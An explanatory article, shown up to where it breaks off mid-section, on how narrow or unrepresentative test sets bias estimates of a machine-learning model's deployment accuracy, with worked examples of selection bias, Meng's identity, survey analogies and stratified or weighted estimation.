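# How the diversity of a test sample affects estimates of model performance under distribution shift

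## What a test score estimates

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Before anyone relies on a model, an evaluator usually runs it on a *test set*, a collection of inputs that have known correct answers and were not used in training. The model's score is most often its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. For example, a hospital might test pneumonia-detection software on two thousand chest X-rays, and a company choosing a language model might compare candidates on a few hundred exam questions.

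The X-rays or questions in a test set are used to estimate how a model will perform on the ones it receives in use. If the test inputs cover a narrower range than the later ones, the score can be too high or too low. Adding more inputs from the same narrow range doesn't fix this, just as ten thousand interviews in one town can measure opinion there precisely without showing what people elsewhere think.

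### The quantity wanted and the quantity measured

The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs, with their correct answers, that the model will receive in use. The *test distribution* is the mix the evaluator drew the test examples from. A *distribution shift* is any difference between two such mixes. The evaluator wants to know the model's expected performance on the deployment distribution, meaning its average score over an endless supply of deployment inputs. But the evaluator has only the model's average score on a finite number of examples from the test distribution.

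*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning, uses the term *generalization inference* for the step from a model's test score to its performance beyond the test examples. A psychologist makes a similar inference when estimating general cognitive ability from a battery of sequence puzzles. In both cases, the score supports the conclusion only under stated conditions. For a model, the usual condition is that the test examples are a random sample from the population of interest.

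In an invented example, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) is used under four conditions. A *condition* is a recognisable kind of input or setting, such as a hospital, language, sensor or type of task, within which performance is roughly uniform.

| Condition | Share of deployment inputs | Accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 38 points |
| B | 30% | 90% | 27 points |
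| C | 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| D | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| All | 100% | | 86% |

The classifier's deployment accuracy is 86%. A real evaluator never has this table. They run the test to estimate the accuracies, and they often have to guess the shares.

### Bias, variance and error bars

If the evaluator repeated the test many times, gathering fresh examples the same way each time, half of the tests might give a score of 85% and the other half 93%.

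*Bias* is the average of the estimates minus the true value. The scores average 89% and deployment accuracy is 86%, so the bias is +3 points. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average; each score lies 4 points from 89%, which makes the variance 16. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance, here 4 points, and it gives the typical size of the chance fluctuation. *Mean squared error* is the average squared distance from the true value. The scores miss 86% by 1 point and by 7, the squares are 1 and 49, and their average is 25. The same figure comes out of a general identity:

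mean squared error = bias² + variance = 9 + 16 = 25

The relevant bias in a test score is *selection bias*, the model's expected score on the test distribution minus its expected score on the deployment distribution. *Sampling error* is the difference, due to chance, between the score on the finite test set and the expected score on the test distribution.

In practice the evaluator has one test set and one score. That is still enough to estimate the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the formula for questions that a model gets either right or wrong. With a score *s* (as a fraction) on *n* independent questions,

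standard error = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *n* )

If the evaluator draws 400 inputs at random from the deployment distribution in the example and the classifier scores 86%, the standard error is about 1.7 points. With 1,600 inputs it would be about 0.9 points, because quadrupling the sample size halves the standard error. HumanEval, a test of Python coding, has 164 questions, and MATH, a mathematics test, has 5,000. At a score of 86%, their standard errors would be about 2.7 and 0.5 points.

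The usual 95% *confidence interval* is the range within 1.96 standard errors of the score, which for the 400 inputs is 82.6% to 89.4%. If many evaluators repeated the test and each computed an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected score.

Miller assumes that the test questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions. The formula for the confidence interval uses only the score and the number of questions, which don't indicate whether that population resembles what users will ask. The interval is therefore for the model's expected score on that population, and it holds for deployment accuracy only if the expected score on users' questions is the same.

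### Naming the target

Some recent work on language models aims to get evaluators to specify which quantity they are estimating. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for stating statistical assumptions explicitly. Its publisher, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities in its announcement, *New Report*. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

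Accuracy on "similar questions" may still differ from accuracy in deployment, because "similar" means similar to those in the test. A universe of graduate-level science questions, however large, may have little in common with a firm's customer emails.

Statisticians call the quantity that a score is meant to estimate its *estimand*. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, shows how one set of results can be used to estimate several such quantities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which language-model agents repair faults in software projects, two leading entries solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 tasks. Ranking them by these percentages compares how many of those 500 tasks each entry solved. Giving every software project equal weight estimates a different quantity from the same results.

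Huang then compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries, treating any gap below 2 points as negligible. In 39 pairs the difference was too small or too uncertain to name a winner, in 5 the leader was clear, and in 1 the result depended on the choice of target. Among these pairs, imprecision was a more common obstacle than the choice of target. But Huang could reweight only projects already in the test, so the analysis does not cover kinds of software that the test left out.

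### Size, diversity and representativeness

People often confuse three properties of test sets. Size is the number of examples. *Sample diversity* is how many deployment conditions the set covers and how much those conditions differ. A *representative sample* contains conditions in the same proportions as deployment, or weights them to match those proportions.

In the classifier example, a test set of 10,000 examples from condition A is large but has no diversity. It is an extreme case of a *narrow test set*, one that comes from only one or a few of the conditions that occur in deployment. A test set with 25 examples from each of the four conditions is small and fully diverse, but it is unrepresentative because condition D supplies a quarter of the examples and only a tenth of the deployment inputs. A set of the same size with 40, 30, 20 and 10 examples from conditions A, B, C and D, respectively,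 would be both diverse and representative.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, measured how much these properties can diverge. They repeatedly drew samples of about 31,300 people from US census records for about 156,500 working Californians. One method reproduced the population's mix of age, sex and race. Two others favoured unusual people to spread the sample over the whole range. They measured diversity by entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the sample in group *i*. Entropy is zero when everyone belongs to one group and highest when all groups are the same size. For race, it was 1.18 in the proportional samples and 1.82 and 1.94 in the two spread-out kinds.

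The proportional samples were less diverse than the others but matched the population more closely. For hours worked per week, a measure of distance between sample and population was 0.07 for the proportional samples and 3.7 and 1.2 for the others. All the samples were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used the samples to train models, but the comparison concerns only who is in a sample, so it also applies to test sets. In the four-condition example, equal shares have an entropy of 1.39 and the deployment mix has an entropy of 1.28, so by this measure a test set can be more diverse than the population it represents.

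Dataset builders are often vague about diversity. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse, and found that only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. They also describe curators who assume that a larger dataset must be more diverse. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that "diversity" can refer to the content of the data, the place of collection or the subject area, and that papers do not always make clear which.

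Representativeness is hard to check because it depends on the population as well as the sample. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Diversity is easier to check, at least for conditions that the evaluator has thought of.

### Two ways for the distributions to differ

Test and deployment distributions can differ in which inputs occur, while the rule that links an input to its correct answer stays the same. This is called *covariate shift*. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The cartoons are new inputs, but the correct answer for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

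Distributions can differ in their inputs, and they can also differ in how answers depend on those inputs, which is often called *concept shift*. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) illustrates both with a model that predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, the model is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people from the groups on which the model often errs, which would be a shift in inputs. Or people with the same recorded details may have different chances of having a job in the two states, which would be concept shift.

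Cai and colleagues study the shift from training data to later use, but the same distinction applies between test and deployment, and it limits how much a diverse test sample can help. An evaluator who tested the employment model on every demographic group in West Virginia would have covered the inputs thoroughly and could still be wrong about Maryland. The remedy is to treat the state as a condition and collect answers in Maryland. The four-condition example shows the simplest form of a shift in inputs, since only the shares of the conditions change between test and deployment, while accuracy within each condition stays the same.

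The two kinds of shift are hard to distinguish where the test and deployment inputs do not overlap. If a test set contains no children, it provides no evidence of how answers depend on inputs for children, so there is nothing to compare with deployment. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows formally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined under such a mismatch and cannot be estimated from data. Cai and colleagues deal with this by comparing the two states only over the kinds of people found in both.

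### The Lincoln Laboratory figure

*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, claims that a test set's diversity governs the bias of the test score, while its size governs the variance. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin wrote for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, who have to judge whether a model is ready for use in the field. They use a test set to estimate the *out-of-sample error*, which is the model's error rate on the full data distribution.

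One figure presents the argument using three coloured lines, each with a shaded band. The blue line in the middle shows the estimate from a more diverse test set, and the orange line above and the purple line below show estimates from less diverse ones. A line's distance from the true error is the bias. The band shows the variance, which shrinks as the evaluator adds examples. According to the caption, low diversity is likely to push the estimate away from the true error "in an unknown direction", and more diversity reduces that bias.

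The figure is an illustration that contains no data, and Brown and colleagues support it with neither a derivation nor an experiment. That isn't a serious flaw in a short guide to good practice, but it leaves open how large the bias is and whether more diversity always reduces it.

Brown and colleagues set a stricter standard in the text beside the figure than in the caption. They ask for a test set that covers the important characteristics of the data, including target size and material, sensor bandwidth and weather, "and the likelihood of such characteristics being realized". The test set should therefore be representative as well as varied, so one with equal amounts of everything could meet the caption's standard but not the text's. They concede that the true range and distribution of inputs may be unknown and that the resulting bias is hard to quantify. They advise also reporting performance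 on separate subsets of the test set, and revising its make-up when expectations about the real threat change.

The Department of Defense's later guidance for the same readers, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists these properties separately. It tells test teams to verify that the training and test portions of a dataset are sufficient in "size, coverage, and representativeness". It also calls for data to match the intended use in how often categories and situations occur together. A test set can have the right shares of night-time images and rain images but still contain no images of rainy nights.

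## How a narrow test set biases the estimate, and why more examples do not help

A few lines of algebra supply the derivation missing from the figure by Brown and colleagues. An evaluator who has decided where to collect examples has fixed the test distribution, so a repeat of the test would bring different examples from the same mix. (Some evaluators choose the conditions themselves at random, which calls for different arithmetic.) The error of a score then splits into two parts:

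score − deployment accuracy = (score − expected score on the test distribution) + (expected score on the test distribution − deployment accuracy)

The first bracket is the sampling error and the second is the selection bias. The sampling error averages to zero over repeated tests and shrinks as the test set grows. The selection bias is the difference between two expected values, neither of which depends on the number of examples, so a larger test set does not reduce it.

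### The bias, condition by condition

Let *tᵢ* be the share of condition *i* in the test distribution, *dᵢ* its share in deployment and *aᵢ* the model's accuracy in it. The expected score is Σ *tᵢaᵢ* and deployment accuracy is Σ *dᵢaᵢ*. Subtracting gives

selection bias = Σ (*tᵢ* − *dᵢ*) *aᵢ*

Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences between them add up to zero. Raising accuracy by five points in every condition therefore leaves the bias unchanged. Only differences in accuracy between conditions matter, so if a model is equally accurate in every condition, the estimate of its accuracy has no selection bias, however narrow the test set.

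The formula assumes that accuracy within a condition is the same in the test as in deployment. This may be false if a hospital has replaced its scanner since the evaluator gathered the test images. The bias then has an additional term, the average over deployment of (accuracy on the test's version of the condition − accuracy on the current version). Changing each hospital's share of the test set does not change that term.

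For a test set from a single condition the formula becomes simpler. If that condition has deployment share *w*, deployment accuracy is *w* × (accuracy there) + (1 − *w*) × (accuracy elsewhere), where "elsewhere" means the average over the remaining deployment inputs. Subtracting this from the accuracy there leaves

selection bias = (1 − *w*) × (accuracy there − accuracy elsewhere)

For the four-condition classifier, whose deployment accuracy is 86%, the formula gives these results:

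| Only condition tested | Accuracy there | Accuracy elsewhere | 1 − *w* | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80.0% | 0.6 | +9 points |
| B | 90% | 84.3% | 0.7 | +4 points |
| C | 75% | 88.8% | 0.8 | −11 points |
| D | 60% | 88.9% | 0.9 | −26 points |

Testing only condition A gives a larger bias than testing only B, even though A makes up more of the deployment inputs. The share of deployment inputs that a test set covers is therefore a poor guide to its bias when the evaluator doesn't know how accuracy varies across conditions.

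### Why the test data do not give the sign

Accuracy outside A depends entirely on inputs that the evaluator has not tested. Suppose that in a second deployment the classifier is still 95% accurate on A but 98% accurate on everything else. Deployment accuracy is then 96.8%, and a test on A alone has a bias of −1.8 points instead of +9. Test results on examples from A have the same distribution in both deployments, so any calculation based on them does too. This includes the usual checks of splitting the test set in half or resampling it many times.

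An evaluator who knows A's share can still bound the bias. Accuracy elsewhere must lie between 0 and 100%, so deployment accuracy must lie between 38% and 98%, and the bias between −3 and +57 points. The score of 95% can be far too high but only slightly too low, because accuracy elsewhere can't exceed 100%. Statisticians call such limits Manski-style bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) note in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that methods of this family can give bounds too loose for practical use.

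The same reasoning applies to safety tests that count harmful outputs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that zero harmful outputs on 520 prompts puts the harm rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But that limit holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. Kaur's counterexample is a model that produces harmful outputs only in one region of inputs, which makes up a tiny part of the test distribution but nearly all of deployment. The test will probably find no harmful outputs, even though the model produces them almost every time someone uses it. Ruling out this case requires an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions.

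### What more examples change

With *n* examples from A, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*), and the bias is 9 points at every *n*. The last column of the table below gives the root mean squared error, √(bias² + variance).

| Examples from A | Standard error | 95% interval around a score of 95% | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 points | 90.7% to 99.3% | 9.3 points |
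| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 93.6% to 96.4% | 9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 94.6% to 95.4% | 9.0 points |

With 100 examples, about 6 tests in 100 give a score low enough for the interval to include the true deployment accuracy of 86%. With 1,000 examples, this practically never happens. The true value is 4 standard errors from the expected score with 100 examples and 41 with 10,000. Adding examples from A narrows the interval around the model's accuracy on A, which makes it less likely to include the accuracy in deployment.

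The score on a random sample of *n* examples from deployment has no selection bias and a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14 / *n*), which equals 9 points when *n* is about 15. So even unlimited examples from A have an *effective sample size* of about 15, meaning that 15 independent random draws from deployment would give an equally accurate estimate. The first 100 examples from A give an effective sample size of 14, and the next 9,900 add less than one. Unlimited examples from B, where the bias is smaller, have an effective sample size of about 75, and unlimited examples from C about 10.

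The narrow sample is sometimes the better choice. An estimate from ten random draws has a standard error of 11 points, so an evaluator who could collect only ten would do better, on average, with a thousand easily collected examples from A. But to know this, the evaluator would need to know roughly how large the bias is.

A narrow test can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second classifier is 88% accurate in every condition. On examples from A, it scores 88% and the first classifier scores 95%, and with 10,000 examples this gap is far outside the error bars. In deployment, however, the second classifier is more accurate, at 88% compared with 86%.

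### When the direction can be guessed

The phrase "unknown direction" in Brown and colleagues' caption is right if the evaluator has only the test results. Most evaluators also know where the examples came from and how they were chosen, which often makes bias in one direction more likely than in the other.

Test data that is easy to collect tends to make the score too high. A model usually does best in the conditions that supplied most of its training data, and those are often the conditions from which test examples are easiest to get. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports that models with strong results on held-out test data routinely do worse in new environments. If errors are concentrated in kinds of input that are more common in deployment than in the test set, the error rate in deployment can be much higher than the test error. Liu and colleagues give the example of the Epic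 Sepsis Model, software that predicts a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and hospitals across the United States adopted it. Critics later faulted it for generalizing poorly.

Brown and colleagues expect overestimates more than underestimates. They write in their introduction that poor evaluation in the defence community often leads people to assume more capability than is warranted. That remark also covers other faults, such as testing a model on its training data, so it's only weak evidence about narrow test sets.

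Less obviously, a test set can be narrow because an earlier decision determined which cases have known answers, a problem that *Beyond the Training Distribution* studies together with distribution shift. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If it approved mainly the clear-cut applicants, a test on past loans will overstate how well a model predicts repayment among all applicants.

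Test cases chosen for their difficulty tend to make the score too low. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that conversations with a deployed AI system often reach a human grader because of a complaint or an automatic flag. Those conversations probably went worse than most.

Whether a hard test set understates performance depends on which problems it is meant to represent. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, needed math problems on which a model could either improve or get worse. MATH-500 had almost no problems left for the model to learn, and a test based on the AIME competition had almost none that it could lose the ability to solve. The study therefore kept problems that the model solved in 25% to 75% of eight attempts. In a new round of 128 attempts per problem,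 the average solve rate was 55%. That figure would underestimate performance on a mix like MATH-500 and overestimate it on one like AIME, so *Phantom Gains* warns against reading the set's raw counts as rates for naturally occurring problems.

Even if the evaluator guesses the sign of the bias correctly, its size still depends on accuracy in the other conditions. Suppose the evaluator knows that A is the easiest condition. Accuracy elsewhere is then between 0 and 95%, and the bias is between 0 and +57 points. This narrows the range of possible biases by only 3 points, from 60 to 57.

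The guess is much more useful when the test is hard. If the evaluator tests only C, gets 75% and assumes that accuracy is at least as high elsewhere, deployment accuracy must lie between 75% and 95%. Without that assumption, the range is 15% to 95%. A test on harder-than-average cases therefore gives a usable lower limit, but the cases must be harder for the model, and inputs that people find difficult are not always the ones on which a model fails.

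### A bound from the distance between the distributions

Evaluators sometimes know at least roughly how far apart the test and deployment distributions are. The *total variation distance* between them is ½ Σ |*tᵢ* − *dᵢ*|, the share of one mix that would have to change to turn it into the other. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. When a test covers only A, the distance is ½ (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6.

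This distance limits the bias. The conditions with too large a share in the test exceed their deployment shares by 0.6 in total, and the remaining conditions fall short by the same amount. At worst the model gets everything right in the over-represented conditions and everything wrong in the others, which would make the bias 0.6, or 60 points. In general,

|selection bias| ≤ total variation distance × (highest accuracy − lowest accuracy) ≤ total variation distance

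For a test on A alone, the bound is 60 points and the actual bias is 9. For B alone, the bound is 70 points and the bias is 4. If the evaluator knew that the four accuracies lay within 35 points of one another, the bound for A would fall to 21 points. The bound is loose because the distance does not depend on the model. A classifier that is equally accurate everywhere would have no bias, but the distance for A would still be 0.6.

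Researchers in *domain adaptation*, the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another, reached the same judgement. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove a version of the bound and call it uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when the model transfers well. Their version uses the sum of absolute differences without the factor of one half. For a test on A, it allows a gap of 120 points between two accuracies, which can't differ by more than 100.

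*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) adds a term for changes in the correct answers and identifies two problems with the distance. The distance takes the worst case over every possible subset of inputs, including subsets unrelated to the model's errors, and it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It is easy to calculate for four labelled conditions, but images and text have no such short list of conditions.

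Ben-David and colleagues replaced it with a distance that considers only the regions on which classifiers of a given type could disagree. An evaluator can estimate a related version without correct answers by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two distributions apart. The more easily it separates them, the larger the distance. But Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, observe that such limits are usually still vacuous, meaning they exclude nothing. The limits must hold for every classifier of the given type, although the evaluator cares about only one.

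Rosenfeld and Garg's method needs labelled examples from the original distribution and unlabelled ones from the new one. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the model under test on the original inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The amount of disagreement gives an upper limit on how much the error can rise. This limit is valid only if the critic differs from the model at least as much as the correct answers do. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports experiments in which this condition did not always hold, so the real error can exceed the limit.

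Liu and colleagues use outside statistics, such as census data, instead of unlabelled inputs. Their limit requires full data on some of the variables that determine who enters the sample, but only the means and variances of the others. It also requires that every kind of case in the target population have some chance of appearing in the sample. A test set drawn only from A does not meet this requirement, so their limit does not apply to the narrowest test sets.

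Looser measures of similarity are easy to compute, but they do not put an upper limit on the bias. Kaur compared the prompts of two safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a word-based scale, similarity was 0.18 among the test prompts and 0.057 between test prompts and real queries, and a neural-network measure gave almost the same result. Kaur notes that the queries represent ordinary use and that the test prompts might be much closer to real attacks. The comparison makes it hard to assume that the distributions match, but it does not show whether the models' harm rates are higher or lower in use than in the tests.

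### Meng's identity

A distance between distributions does not measure how the model performs on them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that includes both the selection and the outcome. Meng had surveys in mind, but the formula holds for any average.

Suppose there are *N* deployment inputs in total, and *n* of them are in the test set. For each input, let *G* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *R* be 1 if the input is in the test set and 0 if it isn't. The sampled fraction, *f* = *n*/*N*, is the mean of *R* over all *N* inputs.

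The test score is the number of correct answers in the test set divided by *n*. Dividing top and bottom by *N* turns this into mean(*RG*) / mean(*R*). Deployment accuracy is mean(*G*), so

error = mean(*RG*)/*f* − mean(*G*) = [mean(*RG*) − mean(*R*) × mean(*G*)] / *f*

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*. A covariance equals the correlation *ρ* times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R*, which is always 0 or 1, is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Putting these in and cancelling gives

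error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*. Meng calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The derivation makes no assumption about how the sample came about. It gives the whole error of one particular test, with sampling error and selection bias combined in *ρ*.

In the four-condition example, suppose the test set is 10,000 inputs from A, out of a deployment list of 100,000, and the score is exactly 95%. The sampled fraction is 0.1, so the middle factor is √9 = 3. The standard deviation is √(0.86 × 0.14) = 0.347. For the error to be 0.09, the correlation must be 0.09 / (3 × 0.347), or about 0.086, which most people would call negligible.

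In a simple random sample, the correlation typically has a size of 1/√(*N* − 1), which is 0.003 for this list. The correlation for the narrow set is 27 times that, so its error is 27 times the standard error of a random sample of 10,000. The effective sample size is approximately *f* / ((1 − *f*)*ρ*²), which again comes to about 15.

A larger sampled fraction would reduce the error if *ρ* stayed the same. But if the evaluator goes on to collect all 40,000 inputs from A, the middle factor in the formula falls from 3 to 1.22 while *ρ* rises from 0.086 to 0.21, and the error remains at 9 points. The correlation rises because the sample contains more of A and still nothing else, so inclusion in the sample is more strongly associated with being easy.

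Meng also explains why nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample. Every sampled input has *R* = 1, and a correlation is defined only when both quantities vary. If one could estimate the correlation, one could use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it from the score.

### Elections, vaccines and chatbot ratings

The correlation can be calculated afterwards if the truth becomes known, as it does in elections. Meng did this for the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, the polls of the final weeks together had answers from about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Meng calculated the correlation by comparing the results of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, with the official count in each state. The correlation for Donald Trump's support averaged about −0.005, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to be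 in the data.

With *f* = 0.01 and a nearly even race, the error is −0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about −2.5 points. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. Someone who treated them as a random sample would have reported a margin of error below 0.1 points. Meng calls this the *Big Data Paradox*, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

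The figure of 400 comes from a guess about the number of answers and a correlation from one survey, so it is only a rough estimate. The state results are a better test of the theory. If the correlation is similar everywhere, the error measured in standard errors should grow with the square root of a state's number of voters, giving a slope of 0.5 on a log-log plot. For Trump's share the slope was 0.44, with a standard error of 0.09. The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's actual share only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and only barely.

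In the same survey, the correlations for Hillary Clinton's share centred on zero, and the slope was 0.15 with a standard error of 0.16. Selection bias therefore depends on both the sample and the question. Similarly, a test set's bias depends on the classifier being tested. Examples from A give a 9-point bias for the first classifier and none for the classifier that is 88% accurate everywhere.

Surveys about COVID-19 vaccination could also be checked, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 answers a week. By May 2021 the survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points, and in April its effective sample size was below 10. A US Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 answers per round was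 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was off by 4 points, and its uncertainty intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The official counts also had errors, but Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10% and reached the same conclusion. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that the same kind of Facebook survey in India, with a median of 25,000 answers a week, had an effective sample size of 2. A conventional survey with about 2,700 answers had an effective sample size of 9, so small surveys can also have selection bias.

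The problem seen in surveys, where people choose whether to answer, can also occur when an evaluator chooses what goes into a test set. Kawano and colleagues reproduced it with ratings of language models. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100 and picked which one to continue with. Picked responses averaged 82 and rejected ones 54. The researchers treated all 68,371 responses as the full population, so that they knew the true averages, and drew samples in which a picked response was about half as likely to be included as a rejected one.

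When 5% of the responses were sampled, the correlation between a response's rating and whether it was sampled was only about 0.03. The estimates were still about as biased as those from a typical opt-in online survey. As the samples grew, the bias persisted, and the share of 95% intervals that contained the true value fell far below 95%.

Evaluators often reduce the number of human ratings they need by having another model predict the rating of every response, then correcting the predictions with the human ratings available. This doesn't solve the problem, because the correction comes from the same skewed sample. The AI judge that Kawano and colleagues tried also scored picked and rejected responses only 5 points apart, while people rated them 28 points apart. Kawano and colleagues recommend drawing the items to grade at random, with a known chance of selection for each, because evaluators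 cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a sample is skewed or whether an adjustment has worked.

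## Covering more conditions and weighting them correctly

A random sample of deployment inputs has no selection bias, but evaluators often have to test a model before anyone has used it. They may still be able to list the conditions the model will meet, such as the hospitals that have ordered it or the languages its users will speak, and collect examples from each. How much this helps depends on how they combine the results.

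If the evaluator of the four-condition classifier collects equal numbers of examples from A, B, C and D and reports the plain average, the expected score is (95 + 90 + 75 + 60) / 4 = 80%. Deployment accuracy is 86%, so the bias is −6 points. A test on B alone has a bias of +4 points, so its expected score is closer to deployment accuracy than that of the test covering all four conditions.

Covering more conditions can make a good estimate worse. Equal numbers from A, B and C give an estimate of 86.7%, which is 0.7 points too high. Adding D makes the estimate 6 points too low, because the test set then contains too much of D, the hardest condition.

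Weighting the same four results by deployment share gives an unbiased estimate of 86%. The evaluator has to test the model under all four conditions to learn the accuracies, and has to get the shares from another source, such as usage logs, admission records or a census.

### Choosing the counts in advance

In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator fixes the number of examples *nᵢ* from each condition beforehand and draws them at random within it. If *sᵢ* is the score in condition *i*, then

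estimate = Σ *dᵢsᵢ*

standard error = √( Σ *dᵢ*² *aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*) / *nᵢ* )

The table compares five ways to use 100 examples. With 25 examples per condition, the standard error is 3.2 points, versus 3.5 for 100 random draws from deployment.

| Method | Examples from A, B, C, D | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, plain average | about 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Equal counts, plain average | 25, 25, 25, 25 | −6 points | 3.8 points |
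| Equal counts, weighted | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 3.2 points |
| Counts proportional to deployment | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 3.3 points |
| Counts that minimise the error | 28, 28, 28, 16 | 0 | 3.1 points |

Random draws do slightly worse than the weighted designs because chance also decides how many examples come from each condition. Fixing the counts removes this source of variance, which is 11% of the total here. The last row uses *Neyman allocation*, which makes *nᵢ* proportional to *dᵢ*√(*aᵢ*(1 − *aᵢ*)), so larger conditions and those with accuracies closer to 50% get more examples. This method requires guessing the accuracies before the test.

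The gain is larger when the groups separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) used confidence scores from an image classifier, or from a stronger one, to group images by how likely the first classifier was to be right. They then chose which images people should label. Compared with random selection, their method needed about a tenth as many labels on one dataset, about a fifth as many on another and no fewer on a third. Sampling each group in proportion to its size never did worse than random selection, but Neyman allocation sometimes did, because the confidence scores were a poor guide to which groups were unpredictable. They were estimating average accuracy over the pool of images they drew from, so their method reduces only sampling error.

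Equal counts also make accuracy estimates for rare conditions more precise. Increasing the number of examples from D from 10 to 25 reduces the standard error of the accuracy on D from 15.5 points to 9.8. The evaluator can oversample D to study it and then weight it at 10% in the overall estimate.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to harmful responses that a language model rarely gives. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives such responses more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their results matched those of ordinary repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The weights correct only for how the responses to a given query were sampled, so an evaluator still needs to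 know how often users send that query.

### Weighting after the fact

Evaluators often use a test set that someone else has already collected. In *post-stratification*, they sort the existing examples into conditions and then apply the same formula, Σ *dᵢsᵢ*. The method comes from survey research, where pollsters use it when, for example, too few young people answer. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) credits it to a 1979 paper by Holt and Smith.

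*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states two assumptions behind weighting corrections. The outcome must depend on the recorded characteristics in the same way in the sample and in the target population, and every kind of case in the target must have some chance of appearing in the sample. In a model test, accuracy within each condition must therefore be the same as in deployment, and no deployment condition can be missing. The evaluator also needs to know what share of deployment cases falls under each condition.

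*Importance weighting* extends the method to inputs that do not fall into a short list of conditions. Each test input *x* gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = (probability of *x* in deployment) / (probability of *x* in the test)

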